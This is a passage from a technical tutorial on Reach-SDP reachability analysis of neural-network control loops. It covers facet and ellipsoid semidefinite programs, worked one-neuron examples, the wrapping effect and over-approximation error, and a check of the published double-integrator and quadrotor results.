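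The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The matrix inequality must hold for every real ξ, including vectors the loop never produces, so a candidate set can contain the whole reachable set and still fail the test.

### A polytope: one program per facet

To bound the next state in a fixed direction a, we look for the smallest b with aᵀx⁺ ≤ b. The matching matrix is

```
S = [ 0     a  ]
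    [ aᵀ   −2b ]
```

because its quadratic form is 2(aᵀx⁺ − b). The unknown b enters M only through the bottom right corner, so the matrix inequality is affine in b and in all the multipliers. The program is

minimize b subject to M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0

with P, Q and b as unknowns. Solving it for each facet direction a₁, …, a_m gives offsets b₁, …, b_m, and the computed set is the polytope of all x⁺ with aᵢᵀx⁺ ≤ bᵢ for every i. Hu and colleagues fix the directions in advance because finding the polytope of smallest volume directly is difficult. Good directions matter most over several steps.

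Each facet gets its own P and Q. Sharing one set of multipliers across all facets would still give valid bounds, but they could be looser. Separate programs can also run in parallel. With six state variables, a box requires 12 programs, and adding the diagonal directions ±eᵢ ± eⱼ for every pair of variables brings the total to 72.

If the goal is itself a polytope, the engineer can use the normals of its faces as facet directions and compare the computed offsets with the goal's. Khalife and colleagues describe a more direct test for networks alone, which also applies to the loop. It fixes b at the required limit, so the solver only has to check whether suitable multipliers exist.

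The result is the tightest half-space that this relaxation can prove contains the reachable set. Hu and colleagues describe it as the tightest half-space containing the set, but the example below shows a gap between the two.

A solver works with finite precision, so its answer may leave M with a tiny positive eigenvalue, or a multiplier slightly below zero. It is easy to repair both. Set the offending multipliers to zero, recompute M, and call its largest eigenvalue ε. If ε is positive, every ξ from the real loop satisfies

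2(aᵀx⁺ − b) ≤ ξᵀMξ ≤ ε‖ξ‖²

so raising b by ε‖ξ‖²/2 restores the proof, given an upper limit on ‖ξ‖² over the starting set. Interval arithmetic on the layers provides one. For ε = 10⁻⁷ and ‖ξ‖² ≤ 1,000, the offset rises by 0.00005.

### An ellipsoid: a single program

An ellipsoid needs no directions chosen in advance. Write it as the set of all x⁺ with ‖Lx⁺ + m‖ ≤ 1, where L is symmetric and positive definite. (Hu and colleagues call these unknowns A and b, but A already stands for the plant.) Its matrix is

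```
S = [ LᵀL    Lᵀm     ]
    [ mᵀL    mᵀm − 1 ]
```

with the quadratic form ‖Lx⁺ + m‖² − 1. The volume of the ellipsoid is that of the unit ball divided by det L, so the smallest ellipsoid minimizes −log det L, which is −log det A in the papers' notation. This objective is convex.

The constraint is not yet convex, because S contains products of the unknowns L and m. Hu and colleagues refer the reader to the paper on random inputs by Fazlyab and colleagues, which removes the products for a network with one hidden layer. The same step works for the loop. Define

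G = [L m] E_out = ( LA, 0, …, 0, −LB, L(B u_max + c) + m )

so that Gξ = Lx⁺ + m, and let e be the vector with a 1 in the last position and zeros elsewhere. Then M_out = GᵀG − eeᵀ. All products of unknowns are now in GᵀG, while G itself is affine in L and m. The Schur complement replaces the condition by a larger one without products:

```
[ M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) − eeᵀ    Gᵀ ]
[ G                          −I  ]   ⪯ 0
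```

To see that the two are equivalent, multiply the large matrix from both sides by a vector (ξ, w). The result is

ξᵀ(M_in + M_mid − eeᵀ)ξ + 2wᵀGξ − wᵀw

For a given ξ, this is largest at w = Gξ, where the last two terms add up to ‖Gξ‖² = ξᵀGᵀGξ and the whole expression equals the quadratic form of the original condition. So the large matrix's quadratic form is never positive exactly when the original one is never positive.

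The computed ellipsoid has centre −L⁻¹m and shape matrix L⁻². If the solver accepts only linear objectives, the software can instead maximize the n_x-th root of det L, which has the same maximizer and can be expressed with linear matrix inequalities. If all next states lie in a plane, the ellipsoid's volume may shrink towards zero without reaching a minimum. An upper limit on the eigenvalues of L prevents this.

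### How large the programs get

The matrix in a facet program has one row for each entry of ξ, or n_x + n_n + 2n_u + 1 rows, where n_n is the number of hidden neurons (the n of the encoding). The ellipsoid program has another n_x rows from the Schur complement. With K = n_n + 2n_u ReLUs after clipping, the unknowns are:

| Part of the program | Number of unknowns |
|---|---|
| starting set: polytope with p facets | p(p − 1)/2 |
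| starting set: box, without redundant products | n_x |
| starting set: ellipsoid | 1 |
| neurons, with all pairs | K(K + 5)/2 |
| neurons, without pairs | 3K |
| next set: one facet | 1 |
| next set: ellipsoid | n_x(n_x + 3)/2 |

The number of multipliers therefore grows with the square of the number of neurons. For the earlier example with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the ellipsoid program has 83 rows and, if it starts from an ellipsoid, 1 + 2,625 + 27 = 2,653 unknowns. With 64 neurons per layer, it would have 147 rows and 9,341 unknowns.

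A general-purpose interior-point solver solves a system of linear equations at every iteration, with one equation per unknown. For a dense system, the work grows with the cube of its size, so doubling the width of the layers multiplies the work for this part by more than 40. For large networks with all pairs included, the work grows with about the sixth power of the number of neurons, so dropping redundant pairs saves a lot of time.

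Neurons that stay active or stay inactive over the whole starting set can be left out of the program. If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron's input is never positive, its output is always zero, and if the input is never negative, the output equals the input. Khalife and colleagues remove both kinds from the network before building the matrices.

### A loop to solve by hand

The smallest loop with a real nonlinearity has one state variable and one neuron:

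x⁺ = 0.75x + u, u = −ReLU(x)

The starting set is [−1, 3], and there are no input limits, so the clipping layers are not needed. With y = ReLU(x), the next state is x⁺ = 3x/4 − y. For negative x it equals 3x/4, which rises from −3/4 at x = −1 to 0 at x = 0. For positive x it equals −x/4, which falls to −3/4 at x = 3. The exact next set is therefore [−3/4, 0]. Bounding the plant and controller separately, as in the introduction, would give [−15/4, 9/4], which is eight times as wide.

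The upper end takes one line:

0 − x⁺ = (3/4)(y − x) + (1/4)y

Both terms are nonnegative, so x⁺ ≤ 0. This bound is exact and doesn't even use the starting set.

For the lower end, the direction is a = −1, and the program finds the offset 7/8. The proof is the identity

7/8 + x⁺ = (1/8)(x + 1)(3 − x) + (1/8)(2y − x − 2)² − (1/2)y(y − x)

Multiplying out the right side shows that it holds for all real x and y. The constants add up to 3/8 + 1/2 = 7/8, the coefficient of x is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, and the coefficient of y is −1. The terms in x², y² and xy cancel. Now let x be in [−1, 3] and y = ReLU(x). Then (x + 1)(3 − x) and the square are nonnegative, and y(y − x) is zero. So x⁺ ≥ −7/8, and the computed set is [−7/8, 0].

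In matrix form, with ξ = (x, y, 1), the certificate is

```
M_in  = [ −1/4    0    1/4 ]      M_mid = [  0   1/2   0 ]
        [   0     0     0  ]              [ 1/2  −1    0 ]
        [  1/4    0    3/4 ]              [  0    0    0 ]

M_out = [   0     0   −3/4 ]      sum   = [ −1/4  1/2  −1/2 ]
        [   0     0     1  ]              [  1/2  −1     1  ]
        [ −3/4    1   −7/4 ]              [ −1/2   1    −1  ]
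```

The sum is −1/4 times the product of the column (−1, 2, −2) with its transpose. The sum's eigenvalues are 0, 0 and −9/4, so the theorem applies. The nonzero multipliers are 1/8 for the product of the interval's two inequalities and λ = 1/2 for the neuron's equation. Each term in the matrix sum is twice the corresponding term in the identity, because the quadratic form of S is 2(aᵀx⁺ − b).

### Why the program cannot do better

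The bound −7/8 is lower than the true minimum, −3/4, but no choice of multipliers improves it. To prove x⁺ ≥ −b, the program needs an inequality

b + x⁺ ≥ τ(x + 1)(3 − x) + λy(x − y) + ν(y − x) + ηy

that holds for all real x and y, where x⁺ stands for 3x/4 − y and τ, ν and η are nonnegative. Evaluate it at two points on the graph of the ReLU and average the results with weights 5/8 and 3/8:

| Quantity | x = 2, y = 2 (weight 5/8) | x = −2, y = 0 (weight 3/8) | Weighted average |
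|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 1)(3 − x) | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| y(x − y) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y − x | 0 | 2 | 3/4 |
| y | 2 | 0 | 5/4 |
| x⁺ | −1/2 | −3/2 | −7/8 |

The averaged inequality is b − 7/8 ≥ (3/4)ν + (5/4)η. The right-hand side is nonnegative, so every provable b is at least 7/8.

The state −2 is outside the starting interval [−1, 3], which a single quadratic constraint describes exactly. But the multiplier τ is one number for all states, so the program enforces the constraint only on average over a mixture, where the surplus of 3 at x = 2 offsets the deficit of 5 at x = −2.

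The same holds for every constraint in larger programs. The program's dual, a companion problem that bounds its optimal value from the other side, is to find the worst mixture of vectors ξ that satisfies each constraint on average. Some vectors in the mixture may violate the neurons' constraints too.

A mixture loosens the bounds only when the average of the next states lies outside the true set. The graph of the next state against x is shaped like a roof with its ridge at x = 0. Averaging points on both sides of the ridge gives points below the roof, which makes the lower bound loose. The upper bound is exact because no average can lie above the ridge.

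If the loop starts in [1, 3] instead, the neuron stays on, and the facet programs return the exact next set, [−3/4, −1/4]. The certificate for its lower end is

3/4 + x⁺ = (1/8)(x − 1)(3 − x) + (1/2)(y − x) − (1/2)y(y − x) + (1/8)(x − 2y + 3)²

The excess in the small loop arises because the program never multiplies a constraint on the starting set by a constraint on the neuron. Khalife and colleagues attribute the conservatism for ReLU networks mainly to treating neurons as independent units and to loose bounds on each neuron's range. Neither applies here, because the loop has only one neuron and [−1, 3] is the exact range of its input. Adding the exact output range as y(3 − y) ≥ 0 doesn't help either, because both points of the mixture satisfy it.

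One such product is enough to remove it. For every real starting state, x + 1 and y − x are nonnegative, so (x + 1)(y − x) ≥ 0. In the mixture, this product is 0 at x = 2 and −2 at x = −2, so its average is negative and the new constraint rules the mixture out. The exact bound follows from

3/4 + x⁺ = (1/2)(x + 1)(y − x) + (1/16)(x + 1)(3 − x) + (1/16)(3x − 4y + 3)² − y(y − x)

The published method does not include products of this kind, and using many of them takes a lot of computation. Pairing each of a box's 12 inequalities with the two inequalities of each of 70 ReLUs would add 1,680 multipliers.

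The excess is larger in deeper networks. Fazlyab and colleagues tested their semidefinite program on random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output, computing an upper bound on the output when each input varies by up to 0.2 in either direction. They averaged the bounds over 100 networks for each depth and compared them with those from a linear-programming relaxation and with the true maximum, found by mixed-integer programming, which tracks whether each neuron is on or off. The times are from a 2019 experiment on a personal computer.

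| Hidden layers | True maximum | Semidefinite bound | Linear-programming bound | Time for the semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 | 8.3 s |
| 3 | not computed | 11.08 | 50.60 | 34 s |
| 5 | not computed | 218.8 | 3,004.9 | 165 s |

The semidefinite bound exceeds the true maximum by about 5 percent with one hidden layer and 24 percent with two. For deeper networks, we can't tell how much of the bound's growth is excess because there are no exact values to compare with. Mixed-integer programming was faster for one layer, at 0.04 seconds, but already took 26 seconds for two.

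### The same loop with an ellipsoid

In one dimension an ellipsoid is just an interval, so one might expect the ellipsoid program to return [−7/8, 0] as well. It returns [−7/4, 5/4], which is four times as wide as the exact set. The certificate is

9/4 − (x⁺ + 1/4)² = (9/16)(x + 1)(3 − x) + (3/2)(y − x) − (3/2)y(y − x) + (1/2)(y − 1)²

so x⁺ is within 3/2 of −1/4. Again a mixture shows that this is the best possible. Take x = −1 and x = 3 with equal weights, and y = 1 both times. Neither point is on the graph of the ReLU, but y − x and y(y − x) are each 2 at one point and −2 at the other, so they average to zero. The next states are −7/4 and 5/4. Their average squared distance from any centre is at least (3/2)², and the program can't certify a smaller radius.

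A facet program depends only on the average next state of a mixture, which is −1/4 here and does not loosen the bound. The ellipsoid program squares the next state, so its bound also depends on the mixture's spread. The spread can loosen the bound even when no neuron switches. For the starting set [1, 3], equal weights on x = 1 and x = 3 with y = 2 force an interval at least 3/2 wide, while the exact interval has width 1/2. Replacing y by x before building the program, as in the pruning step above, makes the result exact.

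Hu and colleagues recommend ellipsoids in higher dimensions because suitable facets are hard to find there. That's a fair reason, but it makes sense to first remove the neurons that never switch, and to run a few facet programs alongside the ellipsoid program. Both results contain the reachable set, so their intersection does too.

The polytope result [−7/8, 0] lies inside the starting set [−1, 3], so a loop that starts in [−1, 3] stays there forever. Such a set is called positively invariant. The interval from the ellipsoid program extends below −1, so it doesn't prove that [−1, 3] is positively invariant.

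Fazlyab and colleagues used facet programs in this way for an unstable plant with two state variables and an input limited to [−1, 1]:

```
x⁺ = 1.2 [ 1  1 ] x + [  1  ] u
         [ 0  1 ]     [ 0.5 ]
```

The controller was a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, trained on 6,284 decisions of an MPC. Reach-SDP could certify that a single step maps a box around the origin into itself for boxes as large as −0.65 to 0.65 in both state variables. No controller could achieve this for a much larger box, because at the corner (r, r) of a box of half-width r, the first state variable becomes at least 2.4r − 1 even at full braking, which exceeds r once r is greater than about 0.71.

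## Repeat the step and find where the excess comes from

A reach-avoid specification covers N steps, but the programs in the last section cover only one. Hu and colleagues cover all N recursively, using the set computed for each step as the starting set for the next. The computed sets are still guaranteed to contain every reachable state, but each one also carries forward excess from the steps before it, and by step 10 most of the excess may come from much earlier steps.

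### The recursion and its proof

With facet directions a₁, …, a_m, the procedure is:

```
R̄(0) = X₀
for t = 0, …, N − 1:
    find the neurons that never switch over R̄(t) and remove them
    build M_in from R̄(t), M_mid from the network,
        and M_out from A, B and c at step t
    for each direction aᵢ: minimize bᵢ, then pad it against solver error
    R̄(t+1) = all x with aᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ for every i
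```

With eight facets, six steps take 48 semidefinite programs, one per facet at each step. The programs within a step can run in parallel, but the steps must run in order because each needs the offsets from the one before. For ellipsoids, a single program replaces the loop over facets, and the L and m it returns are used directly in the next M_in.

The proof that R̄(t) always contains R(t) is by induction. At step 0 the two sets are equal. If R(t) ⊆ R̄(t) at some step, then

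R(t+1) = f(R(t)) ⊆ f(R̄(t)) ⊆ R̄(t+1)

The first inclusion holds because extra starting states can only add next states. The second follows from the one-step theorem with R̄(t) as the starting set.

The theorem has to hold for all of R̄(t), including states that no trajectory visits. A neuron that stays off over X₀ may switch on later, so the software must repeat the pruning test at every step. It must also recheck the bounds on linearization errors. The cart's drag bound of 0.225 m/s² was based on a computed set with speeds up to 0.5 m/s. If a later set includes higher speeds, the bound has to rise, which widens the following set as well.

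The recursion can sometimes stop early. If the loop's equations don't change over time and R̄(t+1) lies inside R̄(t), then R̄(t) is positively invariant. The engineer can then intersect all later sets with R̄(t), or skip computing them if R̄(t) already satisfies the specification.

### Excess inherited from earlier steps

We return to the one-neuron loop x⁺ = 3x/4 − ReLU(x), with the starting set [−1, 3]. After one step the true set is [−3/4, 0], and the facet programs return [−7/8, 0]. No state in either set is positive, so the neuron outputs zero and the next state is 3x/4. The true set at step 2 is therefore [−9/16, 0].

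The recursion starts its second step from [−7/8, 0] and returns [−21/32, 0]. The upper end has the same proof as before. The lower end follows from the identity

21/32 + x⁺ = (6/7)(x + 7/8)(−x) + (8/7)y(x − y) + (6/7)(x + 7/8 − 2y/3)² + (16/21)y²

On the interval, the first term is nonnegative. The second is zero because y = ReLU(x), and the other two are squares. This bound is the best possible for the set [−7/8, 0], because the state −7/8 moves to −21/32. But the loop never reaches −7/8. The second step's whole excess of 3/32 comes from the first step.

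The excess has shrunk from 1/8 to 3/32 because the loop multiplies negative states by 3/4. The true interval shrinks by the same factor, so the computed interval stays 7/6 times as long as the true one at every later step.

Inherited states can also cause new errors. If some of them lie across a crease that no real trajectory crosses, the program has to allow for a neuron switching when it never actually does. The relaxation gap from the last section then reappears at a step where the real loop is linear.

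### Contracting and expanding loops

Let e(t) be the largest distance from a point of R̄(t) to the true set R(t). Let δ(t) be the error that one step adds, which is the largest distance from a point of R̄(t+1) to f(R̄(t)). If f stretches distances within R̄(t) by at most a factor L, then

e(t+1) ≤ L e(t) + δ(t)

With L = 0.75 and δ = 0.01 at every step, the excess never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.75) = 0.04. With L = 1.2, the bound on the excess reaches 0.26 after ten steps and keeps growing.

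L also determines which steps deserve the most effort. An error made nine steps ago is multiplied by 0.75⁹ ≈ 0.08 in the contracting loop and by 1.2⁹ ≈ 5.2 in the expanding one. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, compute the early sets with particular care because small errors there compound over many steps. This suits an expanding loop, but in a strongly contracting one the last few steps matter more.

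The calculation treats δ as constant, but δ usually grows with the set. If every step adds a fixed percentage to the set's size, the computed sets can expand even though all trajectories converge.

### The wrapping effect

Suppose the loop rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step, and the starting set is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. After one step, the true set is a diamond with corners √2 from the origin, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it extends to √2 in each direction. Rotating that box and boxing it again gives a half-width of 2, although the true set is back to the original square. Each step makes the box √2 times as wide, so after ten steps it is 32 times too wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it occurs even when each box is the smallest that can contain the rotated previous box.

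An octagon avoids this excess because it has four diagonal facets in addition to the box's four. Measured with unit normals, the square extends to 1 along the axes and √2 along the diagonals. A 45-degree rotation swaps these two numbers, and the next rotation swaps them back. The octagon bounds the set in both kinds of direction, so its bounds never grow and describe the true set exactly at every step.

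*Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* uses the same rotation as an example and gives the general rule. If a linear map T acts n times and each result is enclosed in a ball of some norm, the enclosure exceeds the bound for the true set by the factor ‖T‖ⁿ/‖Tⁿ‖. (A box is a ball of the maximum norm.)

The boxes can grow even when the loop is stable. Suppose the loop also shrinks the state by 20 percent per step. After ten steps the true set extends only to 0.11, but the boxes grow by a factor of 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13 per step and extend to 3.4. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) states that the iteration x(t+1) = Ax(t) + b converges if all eigenvalues of A have absolute values below 1, but that interval arithmetic, which works with boxes, can still diverge if |A|, the matrix of the absolute values of A's entries, has an eigenvalue of absolute value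 greater than 1. In the example, the largest eigenvalue of |A| is 1.13.

For a linear step x⁺ = Ax, the bound on aᵀx⁺ is the largest value of aᵀAx over the current set, which is the extent of that set in the direction Aᵀa. If the current polytope has a facet in this direction, the facet's offset is the bound, and this prevents wrapping. Otherwise the program must combine neighbouring facets, and the bound is attained at a corner of the polytope that the true set may not fill.

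Hu and colleagues used eight directions for their first example, a double integrator with the same matrices as the cart: ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1), ±(1, −1) and ±(1, 1). When the motor brakes at full strength, the input is constant and A alone determines how the set changes shape. The facet (1, 0) then needs (1, 1) at the step before, (0, 1) needs itself, and (1, −1) needs (1, 0), all of which are among the eight. Only (1, 1) needs a direction outside the eight, (1, 2). When the network's output varies with the state as u = Kx + k, A + BK replaces A, so the best directions also depend on the controller.

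### Dependence lost between steps

A computed set contains the possible states but no information about how they were reached. This matters most for quantities that stay fixed throughout a run. Suppose x(t+1) = −x(t) + w, where w is an unknown constant between −1 and 1, and x(0) = 0. Then x(1) = w and x(2) = −w + w = 0. The recursion computes [−1, 1] for the first step and [−2, 2] for the second, because it lets w take a new value each time. An imperfectly known mass, modelled as a disturbance, causes the same problem. Making w part of the state, with w(t+1) = w(t), fixes this if the facet directions include ±(1, −1), which bound x − w. A box around x and w would still give [−2, 2].

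Without a disturbance, the current state determines all later states, so repeating the step would lose nothing if the sets were exact. But describing each set by its facets keeps only a few numbers from each step and discards the program's other constraints on the state. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) call this loss the concretization error in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*. Using linear programs and a network trained to imitate a nonlinear oscillator, they compared step-by-step bounds with bounds computed directly from the initial set. The gap between the two was smaller with eight facets than with four.

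The size of the loss varies. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, on a cart balancing a pole, the step-by-step boxes became too loose to be useful within eight steps. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), keeping the time steps together made the sets only slightly tighter, though that network had random weights. A multi-step program keeps the discarded constraints but requires solving a larger optimization problem.

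### Choosing the shape and its facets

Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, distinguish error due to an ill-fitting shape from error due to relaxing the network. Better facets reduce the shape error. Any choice of facets is sound, because the program proves a valid offset for each direction used.

This makes it safe to choose directions from simulations. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) simulates trajectories and applies principal component analysis to the states at each step to find perpendicular axes along which the samples are uncorrelated. A box aligned with these axes needs no more facets than an ordinary box and fits long, tilted sets much better. The method wouldn't help with the rotating square, because samples spread evenly over a square vary equally in all directions, so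 the analysis can't single out any axis.

Entesari and Fazlyab instead derive the directions from the weights. If the rows of C are the facet directions of a polytope and an affine layer computes y = Wx + b, they use the rows of CW† as facet directions for the layer's output, where W† is the pseudo-inverse of W. When W is invertible, W† is the ordinary inverse, and the rows of CW† are exactly the facet directions that prevent wrapping in a linear step. If a layer has more outputs than inputs, its output lies in a lower-dimensional subspace, and they add pairs of facets to enclose it. After each ReLU layer, they add facets for the condition that outputs are nonnegative. They do this separately for the plant matrix A and the controller's contribution, then combine the two lists of directions.

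The lists of directions can become long, so Entesari and Fazlyab delete one of any two directions that are less than about 11 degrees apart (cosine above 0.98). For a double integrator, their method solved 74 optimization problems in 10 seconds, while Reach-LP with simulation-guided splitting solved four per step and took 1.1 seconds. The adapted polytopes were considerably tighter, especially at later steps. For a quadrotor with six state variables, their method solved 426 problems in 214 seconds over 12 steps, while Reach-LP took 19 seconds.

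These results don't isolate the benefit of the directions, because Entesari and Fazlyab also bounded all steps from the initial set at once and split that set until the bounds were accurate. The quadrotor's initial velocities also varied by only ±0.0001, which makes tight sets easier to obtain. Still, the rule for choosing directions doesn't depend on how the offsets are computed, so Reach-SDP could use it.

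The number of semidefinite programs per step depends on the shape:

| Shape | With n state variables | With n = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| box, aligned with the axes or rotated | 2n | 12 |
| box plus the diagonals ±eᵢ ± eⱼ | 2n² | 72 |
| adapted polytope | no fixed number | about 36, going by Entesari and Fazlyab's quadrotor |
| ellipsoid | 1 | 1 |

Everett and colleagues tried polytopes with 4, 8 and 35 facets in Reach-LP. More facets gave tighter sets, and computation time grew in proportion to the number of facets. In Reach-SDP, computation time can grow faster because the facets from one step become constraints in every program of the next. With 72 facets there are 2,556 pairwise products, almost as many as the 2,625 multipliers for the 70 ReLUs in the earlier example.

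Most of these products are unnecessary when the directions come in opposite pairs. Suppose two opposite facets require −d₂ ≤ cᵀx ≤ d₁. The factors d₁ − cᵀx and d₂ + cᵀx add up to the constant d₁ + d₂. Multiplying either factor by this constant gives that factor's square plus the product of the two factors, so the program can recover both linear inequalities from one product. The 36 products of opposite facets are therefore enough for exact bounds whenever the loop is affine over the current set and the software has pruned the neurons. Where neurons switch, dropping the other products may loosen the bounds.

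A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, so rotation causes no wrapping, but ellipsoids fit loosely around sets with corners. The smallest ellipse around a square has 1.57 times its area, and in six dimensions the smallest ellipsoid around a cube has about 17 times its volume. If the initial set is a box of sensor tolerances, it is therefore better to use the box for the first step and ellipsoids afterwards. An engineer can also compute both shapes at every step and include the constraints of both in the next semidefinite program.

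### Finding the dominant cause

A few thousand simulated trajectories and some extra programs show where the excess in a given direction a comes from. For the step from t to t+1, compute four numbers:

- s is the largest aᵀx among the simulated states at step t+1.
- q is the largest aᵀx⁺ found by sampling a polytope and simulating one step. The polytope has the usual facet directions, but its offsets just touch the simulated states at step t. The samples should include those states.
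- r is the bound that the semidefinite program returns when it starts from the same polytope.
- b is the bound from the actual recursion.

The total excess then splits into three parts:

b − s = (b − r) + (r − q) + (q − s)

The part b − r is inherited, since it disappears when the step restarts from a set that fits the simulations. The part r − q is the relaxation gap of the current step. The part q − s comes from the shape, because the fitted polytope contains states that no simulated trajectory reached. For the two examples, with enough samples, the parts are:

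| Example | Excess | Inherited | Relaxation | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-neuron loop, lower end, step 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| one-neuron loop, lower end, step 2 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 0 | 0 |
| rotating square in boxes, right side, step 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| rotating square in boxes, right side, step 3 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

If most of the excess is inherited from earlier steps, the engineer should go back to the step where it first appeared, or bound several steps together. If the relaxation gap is large, the engineer should split the initial set or use tighter constraints on the neurons. If the excess comes from the shape, more facets will help, but they have to be added one step earlier. In the rotating example, adding diagonal facets at step 1 moves the right side of the step 2 box from 2 to 1, while adding them at step 2 doesn't move it.

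The split is only an estimate, because simulations can miss extreme states. This makes s too small and usually inflates the part attributed to the shape. Also, r is not a certified bound, because the set it starts from may leave out reachable states.

### Measuring the excess

Everett and colleagues summarize the excess at each step in one number:

error = (area of the computed set) / (area of the smallest axis-aligned box around the sampled states) − 1

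An error of 0 means the two areas are equal, and an error of 1 means the computed set is twice as large. The measure is easy to compute and works for any method, but it can mislead in several ways.

The error is too large when the samples miss reachable states, because the box around them is then too small, and too small when that box contains a lot of space that the loop never reaches. After one step of the rotating example, the computed box and the box around the samples coincide, so the error is 0, although half of the area is unreachable. The unreachable half makes the next box too wide. An exact polytope would have an error of −0.5 at the same step.

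Ratios also exaggerate the excess when the true set is tiny. If the true set is a square with 1 cm sides and the computed one extends 1 cm further on every side, the error is 8, even though the computed set may lie well inside the goal. The same excess per side also gives a larger error in higher dimensions. Sides that are 10 percent too long give an error of 0.21 in two dimensions and 0.77 in six.

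Sidrane and Tumova add up the volumes of the computed sets over all steps and divide by the same sum for boxes around 1,000,000 samples. A perfect score is then 1 instead of 0. Summing keeps a set with almost no volume from dominating the result, but it can hide a poor bound at the last step, which the goal condition depends on.

None of these numbers depends on the specification. For verification, it is more useful to compare the computed offset with the limit in each direction the specification constrains. If the goal requires x₁ ≤ 0.25 and the program proves x₁ ≤ 0.2, excess in any other direction doesn't affect that condition.

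## Judge the verdict: the double integrator and the quadrotor

After the recursion has produced a set for every step, we compare the sets with the specification. Hu and colleagues did this for a cart and a quadrotor and reported success on both. The examples are simple enough that we can recheck some of the claims by hand, and not all of them are correct.

### Testing the sets

Suppose the goal is a polytope with inequalities gᵢᵀx ≤ hᵢ. The set R̄(N) lies inside it exactly when the maximum of gᵢᵀx over R̄(N) is at most hᵢ for every i. If gᵢ is one of the facet directions, the computed offset bounds this maximum. Otherwise a small linear program finds it. The linear program can help even when an offset is available, because other facets may give a tighter bound. For example, if the facet inequalities are x₁ ≤ 0.3, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.1 and x₂ ≤ 0.1, adding the last two gives x₁ ≤ 0.2.

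For an ellipsoid with centre q and shape matrix Q, no program is necessary. The largest value of gᵀx is gᵀq + √(gᵀQg).

An avoid set is often everything outside a permitted region, such as all positions beyond 5 metres. R̄(t) then avoids the set exactly when it lies inside the permitted region, so the same test works. For an obstacle in the middle of the state space, the engineer puts the inequalities of the obstacle and of R̄(t) into one linear program. If no point satisfies them all, the two sets are disjoint. A nonconvex obstacle must first be split into convex pieces. The initial set must also pass the avoid test.

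### The double integrator

Control engineers call the cart on a straight track a double integrator because its position is the input integrated twice. Hu and colleagues steered it to the origin with an MPC that has a ten-step horizon and limits the cart's acceleration to 1 m/s² in either direction. They recorded 2,420 of the MPC's outputs and trained a ReLU network to imitate them.

There are two versions of this experiment. The one usually described comes from the preprint of April 2020. For the version published that December, Hu and colleagues kept the cart and the number of samples but chose a deeper network and a more difficult starting set:

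| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 10 and 5 neurons | four layers of 10 neurons |
| Initial position and velocity | [2.5, 3] × [−0.25, 0.25] | [3, 4] × [0.5, 1.5] |
| Goal after six one-second steps | [−0.25, 0.25] × [−0.25, 0.25] | [−0.5, 0.5] × [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Permitted states | [−5, 5] × [−1, 1] | [−5, 5] × [−5, 5] |
| Matrix rows, by the size formula | 2 + 15 + 2 + 1 = 20 | 2 + 40 + 2 + 1 = 45 |

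The preprint lists the eight facet directions from the last section, so six steps require 48 programs. Each is tiny for a semidefinite program, with up to 216 unknowns, 187 of them for the 17 ReLUs. Hu and colleagues report that the computed sets fit tightly around the exact ones and satisfy the specification in both versions.

The published version leaves no room for error, however. Take the corner of the initial set where the cart is at 4 metres and moves away from the origin at 1.5 m/s. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, its position after one second is

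4 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 5

and its velocity is 0.5 m/s. After another second of full braking, the position is 5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 5 again. The true reachable set therefore touches the limit at both steps. A bound that includes any padding against solver error must exceed 5, so it can't prove that the cart respects the limit. Without an exact certificate, which Hu and colleagues don't provide, the reported success holds only up to the solver's tolerance.

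### The quadrotor

The quadrotor has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. Its inputs are pitch θ, roll φ and thrust τ. Its acceleration is g tan θ and −g tan φ in the two horizontal directions and τ − g vertically. Hu and colleagues limited pitch and roll to ±20 degrees (π/9) and thrust to between 0 and 2g. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons on 4,531 decisions by a nonlinear MPC that plans 30 steps ahead.

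The initial set is an ellipsoid centred at (4.7, 4.7, 3, 0.95, 0, 0), with semi-axes of 0.05 metres for the positions and 0.01 m/s for the velocities. After one second, or ten steps of 0.1 seconds, the position must lie in the box [3.7, 4.1] × [2.5, 3.5] × [1.2, 2.6]. Until then, every position coordinate must stay between −5 and 5 metres, and every velocity between −1 and 1 m/s. Each step needs only one ellipsoid, so ten programs suffice, each with the 77 rows counted earlier plus six for the Schur complement.

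Hu and colleagues report that the sets satisfy this specification too, but no controller could satisfy it as printed. The second coordinate starts at 4.65 metres or more and has to be at 3.5 metres or less one second later. It would have to change by at least 1.15 metres, and the speed limit allows only 1 metre in that time.

The first coordinate has the same problem. From the centre of the ellipsoid, the quadrotor must first reverse a velocity of 0.95 m/s. At full tilt it reaches −1 m/s after about 0.55 seconds, and if it then stays at that limit, it ends at 4.23 metres, outside the goal.

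The plots show only positions and the limit of 5 metres on the first coordinate. The check may have left out the velocity limits, or some of the printed numbers may be wrong, since the same passage gives a 4 × 4 weighting matrix for three inputs. The plots support the claim that the positions reach the goal and that the first coordinate stays below 5 metres, but they don't show that the full specification is met.

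We can't settle the question by rerunning the experiment, because neither version of Hu and colleagues' paper links to code or to the trained weights, and a new network trained from the description would be a different controller. They name their software, MATLAB with CVX and the solver Mosek, but give no runtimes, computed offsets or measure of the excess. Everett and colleagues later reran the double integrator with a smaller network, and they link to their code.

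### Angles, tangents and the real quadrotor

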